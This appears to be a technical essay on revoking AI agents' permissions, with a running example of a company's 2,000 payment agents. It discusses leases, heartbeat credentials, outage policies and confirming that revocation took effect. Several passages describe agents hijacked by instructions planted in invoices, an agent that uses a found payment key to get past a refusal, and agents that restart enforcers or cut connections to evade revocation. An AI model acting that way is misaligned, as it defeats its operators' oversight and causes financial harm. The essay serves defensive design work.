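| Stapling with Must-Staple | 7 days | 24 million | The browser refuses once the saved answer expires |
| CRLSet | 48 hours | 6.9 million | The browser keeps its old list |
| CRLite | 12 hours | 1.7 million | The browser keeps its old files |
| Six-day certificate | 160 hours | 23 million | There is no message to block |

The first three delays come from APNIC's examples. The CRLite figure excludes the time the certificate authority and Mozilla need to prepare an update.

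The company can do much better because its problem is smaller. Mozilla has to compress data on hundreds of millions of certificates, but a list with one bit for each of the company's 2,000 agents would take only 250 bytes. The company could send the complete list every few seconds instead of selecting the important revocations, as Google does. But it would need a complete register of its agents, including helpers that had just started, or it would have the same gap that CRLite has for new certificates.

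The objections to OCSP are also weaker inside a company. An employer already records what its agents do, so a live check tells the employer little new. Forty payment checks a second is a trivial load next to the 140,000 requests a second that Let's Encrypt handled. But the café attack still works if an enforcer allows payments whenever the centre fails to answer. Anybody who can interrupt the connection can then stop a revocation from taking effect, and that may include an agent that can change the network settings on its own machine.

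Certificates differ most from agent permissions in what they allow. A certificate identifies a site, and Firefox checks it when opening a connection. An agent's permission authorises a series of actions, so an enforcer that checked only at the start of a session would let a revoked agent continue until the session ended. The attacker's position also differs, because a thief with a bank's key still has to lure victims to a fake server, whereas an agent with permission to pay is already connected to the payment tool.

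Agents can also delegate some of their permissions to helpers, and an agent that does so is more like a certificate authority than a website. An ordinary website certificate cannot authorise another one, so revoking it affects only the sites named in it. When an authority revokes a subordinate authority's certificate, everything beneath it also becomes invalid, but only in browsers that check the whole chain for revocation. For ordinary websites, Firefox in 2015 checked only the site's own certificate. An enforcer that checked only a helper's own credential would likewise keep accepting it after the company had revoked the parent agent's.

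*Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) points out that when a hosting company obtains a certificate on a website's behalf, the website's owner usually has no direct way to revoke it, even after moving to another host. Similarly, the example company can't directly revoke the accounting service's own key, which the service uses to pay suppliers.

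## Deciding what happens when an enforcer loses contact

An enforcer that cannot reach the policy authority cannot learn of new rules, so it cannot tell whether the company has changed nothing or has just blocked all payments. The company must decide in advance whether a cut-off enforcer keeps applying its old rules or stops. Browser makers chose to let connections continue when an OCSP check went unanswered, which made the check useless against anyone who could block it.

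The centre faces the same difficulty when it loses contact with a machine. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, each machine sends the centre regular heartbeats, and the centre marks it as unreachable if they stop. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, the centre by default then waits five minutes before ordering the machine's programs to be removed. But the order can't arrive until contact returns, and Kubernetes developers warn that the programs may keep running in the meantime. If another machine has taken over the work, two copies of a payment agent could pay the same invoices.

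When Kubernetes loses contact with every machine at once, it treats this as a connection failure and removes no programs. According to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*, all the programs should keep running. That is sensible for a website, but a company that runs agents on Kubernetes has to add its own rule if it wants them to stop.

### Continue, stop or fall back

Most published designs for agents stop actions when the enforcer loses contact. *Faramesh* refuses or defers an action when the agent cannot reach the component that decides whether to allow it, and never permits the action by default. At its stricter settings, *Sovereign Execution Broker* treats a credential as revoked when it cannot reach the revocation service, so an attacker gains nothing by isolating the broker.

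*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) defends stopping by arguing that it turns a hard safety problem into a familiar availability problem. Banks already know how to keep a service running with spare servers and backup sites. The argument is reasonable, but the paper's own system provides no evidence for it, because the paper lists failover across a wide network as still to be built and measured.

Other engineers prefer to keep the system running. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported in May 2026 that its systems now "fail stale" where possible, meaning they use the last known good configuration. Otherwise, its teams chose between failing open and failing closed case by case. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that refusing access may no longer be a safe default once software controls cars and planes. Blocking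 an agent that runs the cooling in a food warehouse, for instance, can spoil the food.

Shaw's system, Oathpost, offers both options through a setting described in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026). When no decision arrives, Oathpost either refuses the call or runs it, raises an alert and marks the gap in the records. The marker shows the company where to look after a bad payment, but doesn't prevent one.

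An enforcer that loses contact can also fall back to a smaller set of permissions. *ARACDE* (2026) adds an outside policy engine to a database with its own permissions. The engine can grant extra access, but if it crashes, times out or returns nonsense, the database ignores it and applies only its own permissions. In tests with deliberate faults, the database never allowed a request that it would have refused without the engine. The drawback is that the engine can only add access, so it could not enforce an emergency block on anything the database already permits.

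### Leases

A lease limits how long an enforcer can keep applying old rules. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defined it as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over something until a set time. In the paper, workstations kept copies of files from a central server, and the server granted a lease of, for example, ten seconds with each copy. During that time the workstation could use its copy without asking, and the server would not change the original unless the workstation agreed. If the server could not reach the workstation, it waited for the lease to run out and then made the change.

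Waiting let the server be certain that a machine it couldn't contact was no longer using stale data. In the earlier Andrew file system, the server made the change without waiting for unreachable workstations, which could keep using stale data for up to ten minutes, until their next poll.

The example company can't postpone a payment block, because the money is already going to the wrong accounts. But if its enforcers hold ten-minute leases on their rules, the company can stop renewing the leases when it orders the block. It then knows that after ten minutes no enforcer is applying the old rules, including any it hasn't heard from.

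The holder has to treat a lease as slightly shorter than the server does:

usable term = granted term − delivery time − allowance for clock error

A slow clock at the holder or a fast clock at the server is dangerous, because either can leave the holder using a lease that has already expired by the server's clock. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals.

Even a short lease can eliminate most requests to the server. If a holder uses its lease R times a second and the lease lasts t seconds, each request covers 1 + R × t uses. An agent that makes two calls a second under a ten-second lease needs one request for every 21 calls, so the company's fleet would send about 190 requests a second instead of 4,000. A lease that covered only payments would save much less, because each agent pays only once every 50 seconds. The load would fall from 40 requests a second to 33. One lease should therefore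 cover the whole bundle.

Gray and Cheriton likewise found that a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to a tenth of that from constant checks, and that longer leases saved little more. Their data came from one computer recompiling a program, so the exact figures don't carry over to agents.

### Heartbeat credentials, step by step

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, replaces individual renewals with one signed message that any number of agents can use. The design is meant to stop helper agents that keep working after the operator has shut down their parent. It has four steps:

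1. The parent agent derives its keys. From its main private key, it calculates one key for signing heartbeats and another for creating helpers. It combines the second with a helper's name to produce that helper's private key. The helper's credential also contains a hash of its name and the parent's public heartbeat key, which ties the helper to that parent.
2. The parent sends a heartbeat every ten seconds. It divides the time into numbered ten-second intervals and signs the current number together with its public heartbeat key. The message is about 168 bytes, and all the helpers receive the same one.
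3. The helper builds a proof. When it wants to call a tool, the enforcer sends it a random number. The helper signs this number together with the latest heartbeat and returns the result with its credential.
4. The enforcer checks the proof locally. The heartbeat must be no more than three intervals old, the parent's signature must be valid, the hash in the credential must match, and the helper's own signature must be valid.

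The enforcer needs only a clock and a saved copy of the parent's public key to make these checks. The operator can stop the parent instead of delivering a revocation to the enforcer. The heartbeats then stop, and the helpers' proofs soon become too old. An enforcer that first starts during an outage has no saved key, so it refuses everything.

Suppose the parent signs the heartbeat for interval 100 at the 1,000-second mark and the operator stops it immediately afterwards. The enforcer accepts that heartbeat until interval 103 ends, at 1,040 seconds, so the helpers keep their access for 40 seconds. If the operator stops the parent at the end of interval 100 instead, they keep it for 30. An enforcer with a slow clock accepts the heartbeat for longer. The general limit is

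window ≤ freshness limit + heartbeat interval + clock error

With the recommended settings, this is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, or 41 if the clocks can differ by a second. If the company's policy authority acted as the parent of all 2,000 agents, at most 1,600 payment calls could go through in those 40 seconds, even at enforcers that had lost contact. The heartbeats would use about 34 kilobytes a second.

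### What the tests found

Deochake reports a window 90 times shorter than with OAuth 2.0, a common standard for access tokens. That figure is a one-hour token lifetime divided by 40 seconds, so it depends on the settings. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the window would be 7.5 times shorter.

The tests with working agents are more informative. Deochake gave five agents running on GPT-4o-mini a stream of tasks and then stopped their parent. With OAuth tokens, they made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens still had most of an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. In another test, an agent followed a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors and kept trying, but the check refused all ten attempts.

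The largest of these tests had 49 agents on four levels. After Deochake stopped the top agent, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit for the settings used. A smaller test with three levels took 8.16 seconds, slightly over its eight-second limit, but Deochake still counts it as a pass.

Heartbeats added about 0.14 seconds, or 0.71%, to the nearly 20 seconds the agents took over five tasks. Each model reply took between 1.3 and 8.9 seconds, so ordinary variation could easily hide or exaggerate such a small difference. The time added per tool call, about 6.5 milliseconds, is a better guide to the overhead. For an agent that makes two calls a second, the checks would take up 1.3% of its time.

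### Where heartbeats fall short

A thief who copies the parent's heartbeat key can sign heartbeats indefinitely. The company then has to tell every enforcer to reject the key, but an enforcer that has lost contact won't get the message. Deochake proposes keeping the heartbeat key in secure hardware. But anyone with the parent's main key can calculate the heartbeat key from it, so the main key needs the same protection.

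Removing a single helper can also fail. The parent is supposed to stop sending heartbeats to that helper, but the heartbeat is the same for every helper, so the excluded one can continue if it gets a copy from another.

The published algorithm has two gaps that an implementer would have to fill. First, it checks only one parent's heartbeat, but a deeper hierarchy needs a fresh heartbeat from every level. Otherwise, a coordinator that had lost its own parent could keep signing heartbeats for its helpers. Second, the algorithm rejects old heartbeats but not those dated in the future, although Deochake's program rejected both. Without a check for future dates, an optional shutdown message would always pass as fresh because it carries the highest possible interval number.

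The larger problem for a policy authority is that a heartbeat proves only that the parent was recently running. It doesn't include the rules' version, so an enforcer could receive every heartbeat and still miss the payment block. The company would need to add the current bundle's version to each heartbeat, as TUF does with its timestamp file.

Lost heartbeats also stop honest agents. In a simulation with 100 agents, losing 10% of heartbeats at random caused 0.15% of legitimate attempts to fail, and losing 30% caused 1.24% to fail. Those rates are tolerable, but an outage blocks every heartbeat, and with the recommended settings the whole fleet stops within 40 seconds. Deochake suggests sending heartbeats by several routes, adding a grace period, or signing some heartbeats in advance. A grace period lengthens the window by the same amount. If the parent hands out two hours of heartbeats in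 advance, its helpers can keep working through a two-hour outage, but also for two hours after the operator stops the parent.

### How long each action should continue

A single time limit for all actions would be too long for payments or too short for reading files. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for connecting agents across organisations, sets different outage rules for different operations. A directory may display old entries marked with their age, but the system must reject, suspend or hold any high-risk call it can't verify and any change to permissions.

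The company can estimate a time limit for each kind of action by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let w be the cost of wrongly allowing an action and d the cost of wrongly refusing it. If orders to block that action come at random, on average once every M days, the chance that the enforcer has missed one grows with the silence. Continuing costs less on average until

t = M × ln(1 + d/w)

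If the company blocks payments once every 90 days on average, a misdirected payment costs $500 and a delayed one costs 10 cents, the limit is about 26 minutes. For reading an ordinary file, where a wrong read costs $1 and a delay also costs 10 cents, the limit is 8.6 days. These costs are guesses, but the two actions would still need very different limits if the guesses were off by a factor of two or three.

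The company might therefore put these stages in its policy bundle:

| Action | First 5 minutes without contact | 5 to 30 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ordinary files | Continues | Continues | Continues for a week |
| Edit shared files | Continues | Drafts only | Read-only |
| Pay a supplier | Continues | Up to $500, to accounts the company has paid before | Held |
| Start a helper agent | Refused | Refused | Refused |
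| Cancel a leaked password | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Agents can't start helpers during an outage because the centre can't register them. They can always cancel a leaked password, because a mistaken cancellation does little harm compared with the serious damage a leaked password could do if left active.

The enforcer should measure the time since its last valid signed heartbeat, not since its last network connection, because an attacker can keep a connection open and send nothing useful. It also has to save the elapsed time so that a restart doesn't reset it. Otherwise, an agent able to restart its enforcer could stay in the first stage indefinitely by doing so every four minutes.

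Holding a payment is usually better than refusing it, because the agent can report that the payment is waiting instead of looking for another way to pay. When contact returns, the enforcer must load the latest bundle and check each held payment against the new rules before releasing it. *OpenAgenet* similarly requires components to verify their material again after an outage and not to treat a saved version as the latest.

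### A two-hour outage

At two o'clock, all 2,000 enforcers lose contact with the policy authority, but they can still reach the payment tool. The agents attempt 288,000 payments before contact returns at four. The table shows the number of mistakes in two cases. In the first, the company issues no order and every payment is legitimate. In the second, the company orders a block at 2:20, and every later payment goes to the wrong account. Four-fifths of the payments are small enough, and go to familiar enough accounts, to qualify for the middle stage.

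| Rule during the outage | No order: wrongly refused | Order at 2:20: wrongly allowed | Order at 2:20: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on old rules | 0 | 240,000 | 0 |
| Stop immediately | 288,000 | 0 | 48,000 |
| Five-minute lease | 276,000 | 0 | 36,000 |
| One-hour lease | 144,000 | 96,000 | 0 |
| Graded stages | 228,000 | 19,200 | 7,200 |

Payments that an enforcer holds count as refused, although the company can still make them after four o'clock.

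No rule does best in both cases. At the costs assumed above, the graded stages save about $4,800 in delays compared with a five-minute lease if no order comes. If the order comes at 2:20, they lose about $9.6 million more than the lease does. The graded stages are narrowly worth the risk if orders come once every 90 days, independently of outages, but few finance departments would accept that risk.

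Limiting the total that each enforcer can approve without contact makes the worst case more acceptable. Cash machines that lose contact with the bank often still pay out, up to a small amount. If each of 2,000 enforcers could approve at most $1,000 of payments without contact, the fleet could lose no more than $2 million, however long the outage lasted. Each enforcer also has to save its running total, or a restart would reset it.

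### An attacker who cuts the connection

An attacker who controls an agent has a strong reason to cut its connection just when the company tries to revoke its permissions. The formula above fails in that case because it assumes that orders and outages are unrelated. If a misdirected payment costs $500 and a delayed one costs 10 cents, the company should stop payments as soon as contact fails if more than one outage in 5,000 keeps an order from reaching the enforcer.

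Stopping immediately helps a different attacker, one who wants to shut the company down. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) describes a system that blocks every action once an agent has been out of contact for longer than a set period. The paper acknowledges that an attacker can keep all the agents in an area halted by jamming the network or tampering with the address lookup system. It accepts this even for medical monitoring and power grids, arguing that acting on old rules is worse. Massacci's objection is strongest for systems like these, since a monitor that stops watching a patient is not in a safe state. *EHV*'s choice is easier to defend for the example company's payments.

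*EHV* recommends several independent routes to the centre and backup sites in different regions, so an attacker has to cut them all. The company can also place the enforcer on a machine that the agent doesn't control, so the agent can't cut the connection.

The number of enforcers that lose contact can also help the company decide how to respond. If one stops reporting while the other 1,999 report normally, the company can ask the payment provider to refuse that agent's credential, which doesn't require contact with the enforcer. If all 2,000 stop reporting, the company's own network is more likely to be the cause, but an attacker who can cut off the whole fleet would produce the same pattern.

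### Keeping delivery independent of the authoring system

Some outages can be avoided by serving policy bundles separately from the software in which people write, test and approve rules. An enforcer only needs to download a file, and a service that delivers files can be much simpler than the authoring software. If enforcers fetch their bundles directly from the authoring software, any fault that takes it down also interrupts delivery.

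The online retailer Zalando separated the service that builds policy bundles from the storage that serves them. *Open Policy Agent in Skipper Ingress* (Jungsbluth and Szücs, 2024) describes how the company built OPA into Skipper, which routes incoming requests to its applications and handles up to two million a second. Application teams keep their rules in their own code repositories. Styra DAS, a commercial control plane for OPA, turns the rules into bundles and publishes them to S3, Amazon's cloud storage, and Skipper downloads them from there.

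If Styra DAS fails, Zalando can't publish new rules through it, but a new copy of Skipper can still start and fetch the current rules. Jungsbluth and Szücs write that the arrangement "only depends on S3 being available". They describe the design but don't report how it has performed in real outages. Copies already running should keep working for a while even if S3 fails, because OPA uses the rules in its memory.

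The separation also protects against the loss of a supplier. In August 2025, Open Policy Agent (2025) announced that OPA's creators and many of Styra's staff had joined Apple. Developers of several Styra tools proposed moving them into the open-source project. One of these tools, OPA Control Plane, builds bundles from code repositories and publishes them to storage at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A company whose enforcers read from such storage can replace its authoring software without changing where they look for rules.

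A bundle can sit in storage for weeks, but a service has to sign a new heartbeat every few seconds. If the authoring software does the signing, its failure stops the fleet as soon as the last heartbeat expires. The company should therefore run the signing service separately, and preferably in two places. If the two copies fail independently and each is down 0.1% of the time (almost nine hours a year), both are down together for only about 32 seconds a year. But a faulty setting or an expired certificate can stop both at once.

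A separate signing service also creates a risk, because it keeps confirming the current bundle while the authoring software is down, and the enforcers continue to treat the bundle's rules as fresh. If the company discovers the misdirected payments during that time, it can't publish a block in the usual way, and each new heartbeat allows the payments to continue. The company needs a tested procedure for signing and uploading a bundle by hand, and the staff on duty need the authority to stop the heartbeats.

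## Revoking an agent's authority and confirming that it has stopped

Stopping the heartbeats halts every agent in the fleet, which is excessive when only one has gone wrong. Suppose one of the example company's payment agents reads a planted instruction in an invoice and starts paying a stranger. The company wants to stop that agent, any helpers it has started and any payments it has queued. It also needs evidence that they have stopped before it can tell its bank that the losses are over.

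### The steps of a revocation

A complete revocation has six steps:

1. Choose the scope. The company can withdraw one permission, everything one agent may do, or the authority of an agent and all its descendants, meaning its helpers, their helpers and so on.
2. Order the revocation. The policy authority records what it is withdrawing and from when, and stops issuing new credentials to the agent. It gives the order a higher sequence number than any earlier one, to prevent a rollback.
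3. Deliver the order to every enforcer that might still accept the agent's authority, including any at other companies.
4. Block new actions. Each enforcer installs the refusal and returns a signed receipt.
5. Deal with actions under way. The company cancels those that have not taken effect and lists those that have, so that it can reverse them where possible.
6. Confirm that nothing more has taken effect, using the records of the services where the effects would occur.

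The scope of a revocation should match its cause. If the payment tool is faulty, the company can withdraw permission to use it and let the agents carry on with other work. If a thief has copied one kind of credential, the company can cancel that kind. GitHub's emergency controls used to act on all of a user's credentials, but *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* explains that administrators can now delete, for example, a user's personal access tokens without touching their SSH keys. Cancelling one kind of credential would be too narrow for a hijacked agent, which can use any credentials it still has. GitHub also records each of these actions in an audit log, but the log is proof only that somebody gave the order.

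### Sending the order through shared signals

Some enforcers may belong to other companies, which don't load the example company's policy bundles. They can receive the revocation order through the Shared Signals Framework (SSF), an OpenID Foundation standard. A transmitter, usually the service that logs users and agents in, signs a security event and sends it to a receiver, which checks the signature. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines access-related events, such as "session revoked".

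The framework allows both pushing and polling. After a push, the receiver replies with HTTP status code 202 ("Accepted"). A receiver that polls acknowledges the events in a later request.

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, by Liu, Yu and Zhang, includes a test with Keycloak, an open-source login server, in which one receiver got its events by push and the other by polling. Until the polling receiver polled, its gateway still allowed the revoked agent's calls, while the push receiver's gateway refused them. After the poll, both gateways refused all 225 test calls. But a receiver that acknowledges a pushed event and then fails to act on it can't recover the event by polling, because Keycloak treats the event as delivered and no longer holds it for collection.

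A CAEP event also identifies a login session, but the gateways in the test stored delegations, so the researchers had to write software to match the two. The example company would need a register that links each session to an agent and its helpers. Without it, an outside enforcer could receive a valid order with no way to identify which agent to refuse.

Microsoft uses the same approach in Entra, its identity service, and calls it continuous access evaluation. A service that supports this feature can refuse a token as soon as it receives notice of an event such as a disabled account, even if the token has hours left. The delay then depends on how long the notice takes to arrive rather than on the token's lifetime.

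### Six stages from order to outcome

Each system along the route can truthfully report success while the agent continues to act. Liu, Yu and Zhang therefore divide a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The issuer |
| C1 | The transmitter has queued a signed event | The transmitter |
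| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event | The transmitter |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the event | The receiver |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the refusal and returned a receipt | The gateways |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period | The services that the gateways protect |

A revocation is complete when

C0 holds and, for every gateway, C4 and C5 hold

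The definition leaves out C1 to C3 because they only track the order's progress. It covers only a declared list of gateways and calls for a declared period, so meeting it doesn't rule out a payment through an unlisted gateway.

The researchers prove that no method can establish from delivery records alone that a revocation is complete. Two revocations can have identical records up to C3 but end differently. In the first, every gateway installs the refusal and no call gets through. In the second, the link from one receiver to one gateway fails, so the gateway keeps its old permissions and a payment goes through. Anyone who has only the records up to C3 must reach the same verdict on both, and so will either wrongly call the second complete or fail to certify that the first is.

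The company needs a receipt to confirm that a gateway has stopped, unless the gateway stops by itself when heartbeats cease. In that case, the company can rely on elapsed time.

The researchers also built a monitor that applies the definition. An operator registers the gateways, the calls and the observation period in advance, so that nobody can leave out a gateway later. The monitor returns one of four verdicts: complete within the declared limits, partly enforced, indeterminate, or violated. A late receipt from a gateway can't erase a violation.

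Only one of the eight test cases was a complete revocation. A rule that treated C3 as the finish classified all eight as complete. A rule that waited for every gateway's receipt classified six as complete, including cases in which the observation period was still open or a payment had gone through despite the receipts. The monitor classified all eight correctly. Since the researchers wrote the cases to illustrate their own definition, these results don't indicate how often each rule would fail in practice.

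The monitor took 3.8 seconds to store receipts from 1,024 gateways. At the same rate, it would need about 7.4 seconds for the example company's 2,000 enforcers. Storing the receipts delays the confirmation but not the block, so it doesn't let any extra payments through.

### The test on 16 machines

To test whether this gap could appear in working software, the researchers set up 16 machines on Amazon's cloud service. Eight ran gateways, and the others ran Keycloak, two receivers, the services the gateways protected, and the test equipment. Each receiver passed orders to four gateways.

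Each round began with a real login session. Keycloak then ended the session and sent a revocation to both receivers. The test then sent 225 calls through the gateways. Any call that got through created a file or a database row, and the researchers counted these at the services instead of relying on the gateways' responses.

They ran each round under three conditions. In the first, everything worked. In the second, a firewall rule discarded only receiver B's messages to its four gateways. In the third, they removed the rule and let the order through.

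| Condition | Receiver B's records | Receipts from B's gateways | Calls that took effect, of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Accepted and stored | 4 | 0 |
| Blocked link | Accepted and stored | 0 | 112 |
| Link restored | Accepted and stored | 4 | 0 |

The results were the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of 16 machines. Both receivers had stored the order every time. An administrator who checked only Keycloak or the receivers could not have told a round in which no calls got through from one in which 112 did.

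The figure of 112 repeated exactly, but it depends on how the test was set up. The researchers had assigned 112 of the calls to receiver B's gateways in advance and predicted that exactly those would succeed. If receiver B had served one gateway instead of four, about 28 calls would have succeeded. Because the researchers planted the fault, the test shows what happens when this link fails but not how often it fails in real companies. They also used one cloud region, a version of Keycloak in which SSF was still experimental, and receivers and gateways they had written themselves.

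A smaller test partly addresses the last of these concerns. On a single machine, the researchers replaced their own decision software with two copies of Open Policy Agent, one for files and one for the database. When they cut off updates to the copy that guarded files, all 112 file calls went through and the other 113 calls did not.

### What a live agent did after the revocation

The calls in those tests came from a fixed list. A live agent can react to a refusal, so the researchers also used the unmodified agent from MCPMark, a public benchmark of tasks with files and databases. It ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. They revoked its session after its first tool call finished but before it received the result.

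| | Revocation enforced | Revocation stored but not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with further calls | 17 | 18 |
| Further calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

The refusals partly caused the difference in the number of calls. After a refusal, an agent made fewer than two further calls on average, whereas an agent that could continue made about 19. The runs compared, with 145 effects and with none, were therefore not otherwise identical. The agent was also weak, passing the benchmark's check in only four of 60 runs. A stronger agent might respond to a refusal by looking for another route, as the agent in the earlier example did when it found a payment key in a configuration file.

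In three of the runs with working enforcement, the agent made no further calls at all. The researchers counted these separately, because an agent that attempts nothing provides no evidence about whether anything would have stopped it. The example company has the same difficulty when it watches for further payments from its hijacked agent. If the agent pays at random moments, once every 50 seconds on average, the chance that it makes no payment in W seconds while still having access is

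e^(−W/50)

An agent that is still active has a 30% chance of making no payments for one minute and about a 0.25% chance of making none for five minutes. A minute without payments is therefore weak evidence that the agent has stopped, while five minutes is fairly strong evidence, provided that the agent isn't deliberately waiting. The company can get a faster answer by sending a harmless test request with the revoked credential through each gateway and checking that every gateway refuses it.

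### Two predictions that failed

Liu, Yu and Zhang also report two predictions that did not hold. The first was that pushing an order to gateways and letting them recover missed orders from each other would be fast without requiring too many messages. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, they compared this with having the gateways regularly check a public log of revocations. They set the limit in advance at 8.1 messages per gateway.

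| Share of gateways whose pushes fail | Method | Revoked calls allowed per gateway | Messages per gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Push with recovery | 0.88 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Checking the log | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Push with recovery | 1.66 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Checking the log | 50.5 | 6.0 |

At 50%, push with recovery exceeded the message limit and so failed by the researchers' rule. But it still let through about a thirtieth as many revoked calls as checking the log did. The example company would have to send about 19,000 small messages to 2,000 enforcers, which is little traffic to accept in exchange for stopping payments. The operator of a network of battery-powered devices might reasonably choose differently.

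The second prediction, based on an earlier model, was that scheduling work by risk instead of treating it all equally would reduce harm by at least 30%. On 204 recorded runs of MCPMark tasks, the risk-based schedule did slightly worse, by 0.09 on the main measure of harm (95% interval −0.28 to 0.53). The interval includes a modest benefit, so risk-based scheduling may still help, but companies have no good reason yet to rely on it.

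### An agent with two sources of authority

Revoking the authority of an agent's descendants is simple if each agent has only one parent. But suppose the company's finance and purchasing coordinators, both agents, authorise the same account checker, which in turn authorises a helper at an outside compliance firm. If the company withdraws the finance coordinator's delegation, should the checker stop?

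Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that it should stop only if it has no other valid source of authority. They treat delegations as arrows that start from a root, a person or system whose authority everybody accepts. If G is the set of all delegations and R is the set that the company withdraws, then

agents that lose authority = reach(G) − reach(G − R)

where "reach" means all the agents that an unbroken chain of delegations connects to a root. The checker keeps its authority through the purchasing coordinator, and so does its helper.

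Two simpler methods give the wrong result. The first cancels the agent that received the withdrawn delegation and every agent below it, which would needlessly stop the checker and its helper. The second cancels only the agents that the company runs. If the purchasing coordinator had never authorised the checker, this method would stop the checker but leave its helper at the compliance firm with authority it should have lost.

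The researchers recorded 500 runs of workflows in LangGraph, a popular agent framework, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single delegation. In 320 of these, a shared agent had another valid source of authority. The VERA rule let all 320 agents keep their authority, while cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation let none keep it. In 880 others, the withdrawal should have reached an agent at another organisation, and the method limited to one organisation missed some of those agents every time.

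VERA's perfect score was expected, because the researchers used its rule to define the correct answer. They also designed the 25 combinations of workflow and input that they ran 20 times each to get the 500 runs, so the other methods' failure rates don't measure how common these mistakes are in deployed systems. The researchers found some evidence that shared agents are common. They extracted 47 workflow diagrams from 28 LangGraph applications written by others, and 31 of the diagrams had at least one step with more than one parent.

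Software that evaluates simultaneous withdrawals separately can leave an agent with authority it should lose. If the company withdraws both coordinators' delegations, the checker keeps its authority because the software evaluates each withdrawal as though the other delegation still supported the checker. This method missed at least one agent in about 21% of roughly 40,000 sampled groups of withdrawals. The software has to calculate the effect of the whole group, or remove the first delegation before it evaluates the second.

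For 2,000 agents, the size of the example fleet, the calculation took about two milliseconds, and checking the signatures that prove the answer took another 464 milliseconds. An enforcer does this work once when an order arrives, not on every call.

The rule determines who still has permission, which is not always what the company needs to know. It would be wrong for payments that need approval from both coordinators, since losing either approval should end the permission. It would also be wrong for the hijacked agent, because withdrawing one coordinator's delegation would leave the agent working for the other. The company should withdraw all of that agent's permissions, whoever granted them.

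### Work that outlives the order

A payment has a commit point, after which the tool can't take it back. The company can withhold the payment if a revocation order arrives before that point, but afterwards it can only ask for the money back. Before it commits, the payment may pass through queues and other companies' systems that the agent's enforcer doesn't control.

Stop commands in agent software seldom guarantee that the work stops. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls built into several frameworks and protocols. A2A, a protocol for agents to work with each other, can cancel tasks only one at a time and doesn't guarantee that a cancellation succeeds. Under MCP, the system that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, has time and iteration limits but no stop command. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have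 already received a message continue to process it after a cancellation. In tests described in *Stop Means Stop*, actions took effect after a framework had reported them as cancelled or timed out.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines actions that are still pending after an agent has stopped. Suppose the hijacked agent queued a payment before anybody noticed. The company cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and confirms that its program has exited. A worker program elsewhere then takes the payment from the queue and makes it.

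| What the company observes | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| The task's host acknowledges the cancellation | The underlying work or a helper finishes anyway |
| The agent's program exits | A queue, a timer or a remote task makes the payment |
| The issuer revokes the token | A job that used the token earlier goes ahead without checking it again |
| Each company's queue is empty | A message is in transit between two of them |

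Their rule requires two separate actions. The first is a cut, which retires the authority in the central record so that nobody can issue or extend anything under it. The second is a fence at every service that can produce an effect. Once the fence is in place, the service refuses any action that depends on the retired authority, even one queued long before.

The company must then show that every outstanding item has ended, took effect before the fence, or has moved to another valid source of authority. The last option lets the account checker continue working for the purchasing coordinator, but only after an explicit transfer, so that it can't keep using the finance coordinator's authority under another name. The company must also match every message sent between services with an acknowledgement from the recipient.

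The procedure returns "quiescent" if nothing can still take effect under the old authority, "not quiescent" if something is known to be outstanding, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. It never treats a missing answer as "quiescent", however long it has waited.

Zhu and Wang tested the rule with a program that had already scheduled an action when the order came. Cancellation alone let the action through in both attempts, and a cut without a fence let it through in the only attempt. With both a cut and a fence, the service refused the action twice. It also refused the action after a restart and when a second program was using old data. All 17 test cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified beforehand, and a separately written checker confirmed the results.

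The tests ran on one system without any outside services, so they confirm that the rule is coherent and that the software follows it. They don't show that real payment providers would cooperate, which is the harder part. The example company's accounting service pays suppliers with its own key. If the service offers no way to install a fence or list pending payments, the verdict stays "indeterminate" no matter what the company does to its own agents. A company should check for these features when it chooses the service, because without them its only options in an emergency may be to call the provider or ask the bank to block payments.

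### Agents that somebody copies, replaces or restores

Copying an agent, upgrading it or restoring it from a backup can bring back authority that the company thought it had withdrawn. Suppose an agent has spent $3,000 of its $5,000 allowance. If the company copies the agent along with its allowance, the two copies may have $2,000 each, or $4,000 in total. If the company restores the agent from a backup from before it spent anything, the saved total may show that it has spent nothing.

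In a second paper, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, tie authority to a numbered generation of an agent instead of to its code. A ledger outside the agent's control records what each generation may do and what it has spent. The main rules are:

- Replacing an agent takes a single step that stops the old generation and starts the new one, so a crash can't leave both active.
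- Copying an agent divides the remaining allowance. The two copies in the example would share $2,000.
- Revoking a generation also revokes all its descendants, including any that are offline and reconnect later. A descendant can continue only with a new grant from an independent source.
- Restoring a backup creates a new generation with a new number. It needs a new decision about its permissions, and it can't recover money already spent, even if its code is identical to the old version.

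Even when an allowance is divided between two copies, they may be able to combine permissions that are harmless separately but harmful together. For example, one copy might be able to read confidential files and the other to send messages outside the company. The researchers therefore require a single valid grant to cover the whole action, from the data to its destination.

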